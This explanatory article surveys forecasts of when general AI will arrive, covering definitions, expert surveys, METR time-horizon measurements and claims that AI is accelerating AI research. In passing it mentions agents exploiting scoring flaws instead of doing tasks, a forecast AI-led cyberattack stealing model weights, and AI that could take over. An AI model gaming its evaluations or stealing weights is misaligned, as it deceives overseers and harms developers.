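# Forecasting When General AI Will Arrive, and Investing While the Date Is Disputed

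## What is being forecast and how a forecast is stated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, and forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to the second half of the century. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), part of the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report, includes the entry "AGI 2027". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert puts AGI at 2050. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says AGI has already arrived.

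Forecasters do not all have the same event in mind. Some judge AI by its consequences rather than by what it can do in a test. Their usual term is transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Modellers often turn this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

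An AI system that could do most office work might not noticeably change the economy for years, because it would first have to spread into everyday use across firms and households, a process usually called diffusion. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, though trying a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around electric motors.

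Investors need two more terms to track when money is spent and received. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the 2026 plans of four American cloud companies at about $733 billion. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. By the report's figures, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer. The later figure means that they took in a little under $9 billion in the latest month, not that they had already received $105 billion. If growth was steady, they took in roughly $40 billion over the whole eight months.

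### A single year and the distribution behind it

Forecasters call their view of the arrival date a timeline. A properly stated timeline is a probability distribution that spreads 100% of the probability over all the years in which a stated milestone might arrive, including "never". Daniel Kokotajlo, who has a reputation as a leading believer in early dates, publishes his timeline. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out Kokotajlo's distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Kokotajlo's milestone is an AI system "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks".

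The mode of Kokotajlo's distribution, the single most likely year, is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. His median, the date by which he thinks arrival is as likely as not, is 2030. His 80% interval starts in 2027, by which he gives arrival a 10% chance, and ends some time after 2050, when that chance reaches 90%.

The distribution is lopsided, or right-skewed, because an event that has not happened yet cannot arrive earlier than today but could be decades away. In Kokotajlo's forecast, the 10% date is about three years before the median, and the 90% date is more than twenty years after it. A single year does not convey this spread. For example, "2028" is a date that Kokotajlo himself thinks AGI will probably miss. As Ord remarks, people who hear "about four years" will understand something like three to five, and so overlook the one-in-ten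 chance that AGI arrives within a year and the one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 25.

Ord also divides the same distribution by American presidential term, giving a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% in later terms. Although the next term is the most likely, a planner who prepared only for that one would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

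Those figures also show how a forecaster's median can move later as time passes, even if he hasn't changed his mind about anything. Suppose the milestone has not arrived by January 2029 and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else in the meantime. He must remove the 28% he gave to arrival before then and rescale the remaining 72%. The chance of arrival during the next term then rises from 35% to about 49%, and his median moves back about three years, from 2030 to around the start of 2033.

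Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported in April that the *AI 2027* authors had pushed the likely arrival of AGI back to between 2029 and 2032. They had real evidence for the change, having estimated that progress was running at about two-thirds of the pace they had expected. But some slippage of this kind is arithmetic rather than a response to evidence, and a reader who sees only the old and new dates cannot tell how much. According to Ord, 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median a few years earlier, but by the time the group wrote the scenario it was an illustrative early case, not quite the prediction people took it for.

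Some forecasters fix the year and state the probability instead. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with unusually good records, gave about a 28% chance in 2023 that AGI would arrive by 2030. Quoting that as "Samotsvety says 2030" would be a mistake, because the group thought arrival by 2030 unlikely and its median must be later.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

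The best evidence on how much a question's wording matters comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways, giving each version to a different group of respondents.

One version asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, on the "full automation of labour", defined an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines could carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked when this would be true of all occupations. In both versions, respondents were instructed to leave aside work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

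Respondents put a 50% chance on machines beating people at every task (high-level machine intelligence) by 2047, and a 50% chance on machines beating them at every occupation (full automation of labour) by 2116. This gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should beat them at every occupation too, or come very close. The same two questions also produced a gap of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. The two forecasts are much closer at the early end, with a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations.

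"We do not know what accounts for this gap," Grace and colleagues write, but they offer several possibilities. It may be a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently depending on its wording. Respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely related than logic suggests. The surrounding text differed too. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

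That last difference seems the most natural explanation. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating every job. Nobody has isolated this effect, though, so the explanation remains a guess. Another result in the survey suggests that 2116 is the outlier. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, and extended that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 from the direct question about tasks and 93 from the question about occupations.

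Sarma and colleagues account for the gap differently, describing full automation of labour as something that requires economic deployment as well as capability. The instruction about feasibility rules that reading out, at least on paper, although some respondents may have ignored it. Their review also shows how easily a date comes loose from its definition. At one point it attaches the survey's result to AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a much easier milestone and comes from an earlier survey by other people. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the RAND researchers then checked and revised it.)

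The form of the question changed the answer even when the definition stayed the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years by which they would be 10%, 50% and 90% confident. They gave the other half a set of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

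A group's forecast also depends on how researchers combine individual answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute instead reports the median expert's answer, which is the middle one when all the answers are ranked. A minority with extreme views shifts an average more than a median.

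### The definitions in use

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for accuracy on short-range questions), has written one of the most demanding definitions of AGI. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, measured by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

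Each clause pushes the date back. "Every occupation" means that the date depends on the occupation AI takes longest to master. "Commercially available" excludes systems that a company keeps in its own laboratory, and the limit on cost excludes working demonstrations that nobody could afford to run. The institute's own footnote describes the milestone more loosely, as AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, though top human performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

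The 2050 date also applies only if AGI in this sense exists before 2100, a condition that newspapers omit when they report "experts say 2050". The median expert gives this condition an 80% chance of being met. If it is met, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 50%, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. This is a rough estimate because the two figures are medians of separate questions. The date with an even chance would then fall in the late 2050s.

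| Milestone | Does physical work count? | Must it be on sale? | Who rules that it has arrived? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI 2027" | Not stated | Not stated | The report's own authors | 2027, no probability given |
| Kokotajlo's top-expert AI | No | No | Nobody named | Median 2030 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Yes | No | Nobody named | 50% by 2047 |
| AGI as the expert panel defines it | No | Yes, at no more than five times the cost of labour | A majority of the panel | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
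| Full automation of labour | Yes | No | Nobody named | 50% by 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence is three years earlier than the panel's date for AGI, even though its definition is more demanding, covering physical tasks such as wiring a house and allowing no exceptions. The two forecasts come from different groups of people, who answered in 2023 and 2026 and evidently disagree about more than definitions. A cleaner comparison comes from 2023, when Kokotajlo and the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil all forecast the same milestone, AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, and their medians were still very far apart. Ord, who reproduces the three curves, notes that they nonetheless overlap a good deal. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement across the field, but that people in the same organisation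 who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, has separate questions on "weakly general" AI and the "first general AI system". In July 2026 it listed forecasts of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general system. Sarma and colleagues warn that the site's criteria are easier to meet than many common definitions of general AI. A public forecasting question needs conditions that someone can check. These conditions are narrower than the idea behind them and therefore easier to meet, so forecasting sites will tend to show earlier dates than surveys. This doesn't always hold, because some Metaculus criteria include a robotics test that purely cognitive definitions lack.

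OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", but leaves open how much "most" is and which work counts. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, had agreed the year before on a more precise test, under which AGI would be treated as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Accountants could apply this test, which is presumably why it suited a contract, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. A firm might earn the money with a narrow product that everybody needs, or build a fully general system and earn little profit because competitors drive the price down to cost.

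In a 2025 paper that Sarma and colleagues summarise, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided human cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, perception and memory, and scored AI systems against a well-educated adult without setting a threshold. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with severe weakness in long-term memory. People can use such a scale to track progress without agreeing on a threshold, but the score alone does not show what a system at 90% could do for an employer, because that depends a good deal on which 10% is missing.

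### What makes a forecast resolvable

A forecast is resolvable if people who disagree about the future today will have to agree, once the date has passed, on whether it came true. The State of AI Report (2026) has a sensible rule on its grading page that each prediction should contain a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and many of its predictions do. In 2025 Benaich's team forecast that a major retailer would report more than 5% of online sales from checkout by AI agents, and that spending on AI agent advertising would reach $5 billion. A year later the team could establish neither figure and graded the forecast a miss.

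The State of AI Report's prediction "AGI 2027" does not meet the rule. Its entry on the predictions page contains only those two terms, with no definition or probability. In the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), Lee (2026) compares it with predictions from the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute and finds that only the State of AI Report leaves its milestone undefined. The deadline is also unclear. The report is published each October with grades for the previous year's predictions, so this one may be graded before 2027 ends.

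The other eight predictions on the page are more specific. One is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a closed frontier system from a leading laboratory. Another is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research given equal time and compute. The forecasting team has had to grade a vague prediction of its own before. In 2018 it predicted that deep learning would continue to dominate the discussion without major alternatives, and the following year it gave itself a partial mark, commenting that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this".

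The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, takes the opposite side in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, writing that AGI will not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Without a shared definition of AGI, he and Benaich could look at the same systems in December 2027 and each claim to have been right, even though their disagreement appears straightforward. A fixed list of challenges only partly solves this problem. When Marcus reviewed 2025, he could say only that AI systems had solved no more than four "or maybe any" of the Marcus–Brundage tasks, one such list.

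The Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its expert panel agrees that it has. This vote will produce an answer, but it also means that the experts are partly forecasting one another's opinions. The panel might take years to recognize AGI, or might declare it too early because of an impressive product launch.

Questions about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, are the easiest to settle. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports forecasts of the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, at the end of 2025. The median forecast was 88%, and the result was 81%. But a score on programming problems is much narrower than a claim about nearly all cognitive work, and questions generally become easier to settle as they get further from what people want to know.

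### The claim that AGI already exists

Huang's announcement illustrates these distinctions because he stated his test. R&D World reports that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, and that by AGI he meant an AI agent able to create an app that goes viral, is worth a billion dollars for a short while and then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Running a company is a mainly non-physical occupation, so under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, his answer implies that AGI does not exist yet. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, described himself in the same week's coverage as "70 to 80% there". He expects that within a couple of years AI will be uneven but able to handle almost any intellectual task a person does at a computer.

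Academics have also argued that the best current systems should count as AGI, in a February 2026 piece in *Nature* that Ord mentions. He sets the bar somewhat higher but concedes that the matter is open to debate. He compares the situation to hikers climbing towards a cloud, who can see it clearly from the valley and make sensible plans for entering it, but as the mist thickens around them, no single step takes them inside. For his own forecasts, Ord uses a later milestone, AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, or that has doubled the rate of technological progress. He chose it because most plans that people make today need to produce results before that point, or risk severe disruption after it.

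## The case that general AI is a few years away

In the February 2026 podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive why he thought AGI was one year away rather than ten. Amodei gave a 90% chance that it would arrive within ten years. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years, arriving between early 2027 and early 2029.

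His milestone is a "country of geniuses in a data center," meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually, can use the computer interfaces people use for digital work, and can interact with the physical world. He said no such system existed yet. Half of his remaining 10% covers disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the world's main chip factories. The other half covers the chance that AI never masters work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

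Amodei's odds leave a 40% chance that general AI arrives between early 2029 and early 2036. Later in the interview he sounded more certain, saying he had "very high conviction" that AI would reach that level within a few years. Anthropic had earlier predicted powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called that date unlikely but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all.

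Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI around 2030. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues) reported that Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had all predicted it within five years. The claim came with no definition of AGI, so it supports little more than a rough date. According to *2027*, a personal newsletter by therandomarchivist, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

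OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target rather than a forecast. It describes a system that can advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported in November that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company may miss the date, according to the news summary site The Gentle Light. AI research is also only one occupation, so OpenAI could hit the target without having built AGI.

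The AI Futures Project gives dates for several steps on the way to general AI. The first is the automated coder, an AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030, both about a year and a half earlier than in the previous update. The next step is a superhuman AI researcher, an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

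On 10 November 2026, the group substantially changed its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the superhuman researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had been 2030, but he co-authored the update, so his older distribution no longer describes his view.

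### Why Amodei thinks scale is enough

In 2017 Amodei wrote an internal document arguing that progress in AI depends on a short list of inputs, mainly computing power, the amount and breadth of data, the length of training, and a training goal on which a model can keep improving. It argued that clever new techniques matter little. He still believes this. Developers first trained language models to predict text, and now add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Amodei says that performance on these tasks rises by a similar amount each time the length of training is multiplied by the same factor, first in mathematics contests and now in a wide variety of work.

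He also expects skills learned on particular tasks to transfer to other tasks, because he has seen this happen with text. Early models trained on a narrow collection, such as fiction, were poor at predicting other kinds of writing. Models generalised once developers trained them on text from across the internet.

Patel's main doubt was about learning on the job. His video editors spend months learning his and his audience's tastes, but a language model that does a seven-out-of-ten job on its first day has no comparable way to improve. Amodei replied that a model can take in about a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, which he compared to days of human learning. He said coding agents already learn an unfamiliar codebase by reading it. Patel thought coding was a special case because the codebase records so much of what a newcomer needs to know.

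Amodei also answered that Anthropic is working on models that learn continually, and that it has "a good chance" of succeeding within a year or two. He doesn't think trillions of dollars in revenue depend on continual learning. But if the full country of geniuses requires it, his date depends on solving a research problem that was still open when he gave it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

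If scale keeps producing broader skill, the improvement should be measurable. The most cited measurement comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main metric, the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human.

METR currently uses 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear success criterion that a computer can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, or uses experts' estimates where it lacks reliable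 timings.

The AI agent attempts each task six times. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight, presumably from an earlier round.) Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and rescore them.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's results. The curve relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write it is:

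p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which (t/h)^b equals one quarter. If b were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An agent with that horizon is expected to succeed on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chances vary widely from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

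| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

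All the values except the last come from the revision that METR (2026) released in January. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction reduced recent models' values by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so on a trend that doubles every four months, it would delay a forecast by less than six weeks.

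The trend's speed matters far more, and METR's own estimates of it differ. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. January's revision gave a doubling time of 196 days over the same long period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. All of these figures predate the March correction. They also depend on the choice of tasks. The older task set gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, and the new tasks shortened those times by lowering GPT-4's estimated horizon and raising GPT-5's by 55%. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months in April.

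### How long until a year's work

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. Counting from March 2026, the horizon would reach a year of work in July 2028 if it doubles every four months, and in spring 2030 if it doubles every seven. At the 89-day rate, it would get there in late 2027.

The starting value of 16 hours is a lower bound. METR considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how much longer Mythos Preview's horizon was. If it was actually 32 hours, each date moves one doubling earlier, to March 2028 at the four-month rate and autumn 2029 at the seven-month rate.

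A year-long horizon would mean that AI succeeds at about half of the year-long tasks in a mostly software-based collection, which would not by itself be AGI because those tasks are much tidier than ordinary jobs. METR also bases task lengths on the times of people who are new to each project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an experienced colleague.

The horizon also depends heavily on how easy the work is to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the horizon appears to be a half to a third as long as on METR's. A factor of 20 is a little over four doublings, so if the horizon doubles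 every four months, the same system could be nearly a year and a half ahead of METR's trend on the easily verified tasks and several months behind it on the randomly picked ones.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Extending a trend with a fixed doubling time assumes that research continues at its recent pace. Amodei and the AI Futures Project expect the pace to quicken, because AI systems increasingly do the research that produces their successors.

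Most of the figures for this come from the companies themselves. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude, its family of models, had written more than 80% of the code merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind those percentages. Amodei had told Patel in February that AI was writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic. That is hard to fully reconcile with the later figure for merged code, although lines written and code merged are different measures.

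Amodei himself calls the share of lines of code written by AI "a very weak criterion". A model can write every line while people still decide what to build, set up the computers, test the result and fix what went wrong. He cites Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The work then takes 55% of the original time, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. In February Amodei put the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

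METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in the autumn, after 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and interviews with about 15 staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR as saying it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

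The clearest public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

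In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect, estimating that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Patel mentioned a study of experienced developers who felt more productive with AI even though their output fell by about 20%.

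Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but had no part in its assessment, in which METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

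### Turning measurements into a date

The AI Futures Project originally used time horizons alone to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. Its researchers chose the horizon that such a system would need, then estimated when AI would reach it. They were never sure which horizon was right. In April Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years of work to one, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

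Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods in August. The one they trust most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they track the part above 1 and assume that it grows exponentially:

uplift after m months = 1 + (present uplift − 1) × 2^(m/d)

For Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project lists a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The doubling time applies to the part of the uplift above 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028 if we count from August 2026.

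Lowering the present uplift delays the forecast more than raising the required uplift does. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds only about four months. An earlier METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought these numbers were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the present uplift is 1.2, the automated coder arrives in spring 2029, and if it is 1.04, in spring 2030. Kokotajlo's chosen doubling time is already longer than the roughly 3.5 months that Anthropic's staff surveys imply, partly because he defers to colleagues who think progress is slower.

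The revenue method relates a leading AI company's annualised revenue to its models' capability. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch index, which is about a year's progress at the current rate. The researchers guess how much revenue a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder, then work out when its models would reach the matching score. They expect revenue growth to slow from its recent tenfold a year, and use a current rate of five to seven times a year.

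For each method, the group's full model uses effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in software efficiency. The simulations then include the effect of automation on research itself. Each author takes a weighted average of the three methods' results and adjusts it by judgement. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. Brendan Halstead, the third author, lowers the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

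All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement should probably add only a little confidence, because he chose the inputs to all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

Lifland and colleagues then calculated from METR's November assessment that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and the median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. The dates were later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, and simpler extrapolations gave dates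 from July 2027 to mid-2028.

An observation this surprising could mean that progress was faster than the model allowed, or that the observation is too high. METR's range for the total acceleration, from all causes, goes down to 1.3, and at that level much of the reason for the November change disappears. The forecasters published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would undermine the main conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November review of the new forecasts, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and wants a pause until safety work catches up.

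### The financial motive

Chief executives of AI companies benefit when people believe AGI is near, because that belief attracts investors, customers and staff. This concern is stronger for Anthropic because, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public.

When Patel asked whether AI really made programmers more productive, Amodei replied that competition leaves Anthropic no time to fool itself, and that the models it launches every few months show whether its tools work. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that Anthropic's engineers are deluded about their own productivity, but the company could still know the truth and describe it generously to investors.

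Amodei's behaviour is somewhat better evidence. In September, during METR's assessment, he publicly called on the industry to slow down, which could cost Anthropic money if others agreed. A sceptic could reply that warning about a product's power also advertises it. The S-1 statement carries legal risk if it misleads investors, but companies tend to list every conceivable danger in these filings, so "may imminently meet" is weaker evidence than it sounds.

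Several people who expect AGI soon have little to gain by saying so. Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company, putting about $2 million of equity at risk. OpenAI later let him keep it, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but it accepts access to their models and free use of them. Depending on that access gives METR some reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

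The financial motive is therefore a good reason to discount Amodei's even odds and Anthropic's 26%. It matters much less for the time horizons, because METR publishes the data and analysis code behind them. It is harder to judge how much the motive should count against the acceleration estimate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions and that many of them match his. He says the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, but he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

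## The case that it is a decade or more away

The redactions gave sceptics a ready objection to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much", but adds that some people who used to doubt such warnings have partly changed their minds. The main arguments for later dates are older than this dispute and don't depend on METR being wrong. One is that today's methods lack an ability that general intelligence requires, and another is that AI systems do much better on tests than they would in real jobs. Other writers expect even very capable AI to change the economy slowly.

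These arguments concern different milestones, though people often conflate them. A missing ability would delay both AGI and its effects, while a slow-moving economy would delay only the effects.

### Abilities that today's systems may lack

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. He thought AI agents had too many weaknesses to do an employee's job, and that researchers would need about ten years to fix them.

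One of those weaknesses is the lack of continual learning, which Patel later raised with Amodei. Developers normally freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, so a thousand hours of work at a company don't change the weights, however much the model can read in a single session.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a system can't acquire this ability by imitating people who have it. Developers first train a language model to continue human text, which records what people knew when they wrote it but very little about how their brains changed as they learned. More training of this kind would produce a better imitation of an expert, but not a system that could become an expert by itself.

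Developers no longer rely on imitation alone. Reinforcement learning already changes a model's weights in response to its own results, so the method for learning from experience partly exists, but developers switch it off before release. They have a commercial reason to do this, because if every customer's copy kept learning, the developer would have to run a separate model for each customer. Each copy would also have to start learning again when the next version came out a few months later.

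Continual learning might not help much if the model needs many examples to learn each task. If a new employee picks up a task after five demonstrations, an agent that needed a hundred times as many would need 500, and few managers would provide them. This is why lists of what AI still lacks often include learning from few examples alongside continual learning.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence. Text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, and he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He wants systems that learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data, and that plan by predicting the results of their actions. His objection is strongest if AGI is defined to include physical work and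 weaker if AGI only has to do office work, unless office work depends on physical common sense more than it appears to.

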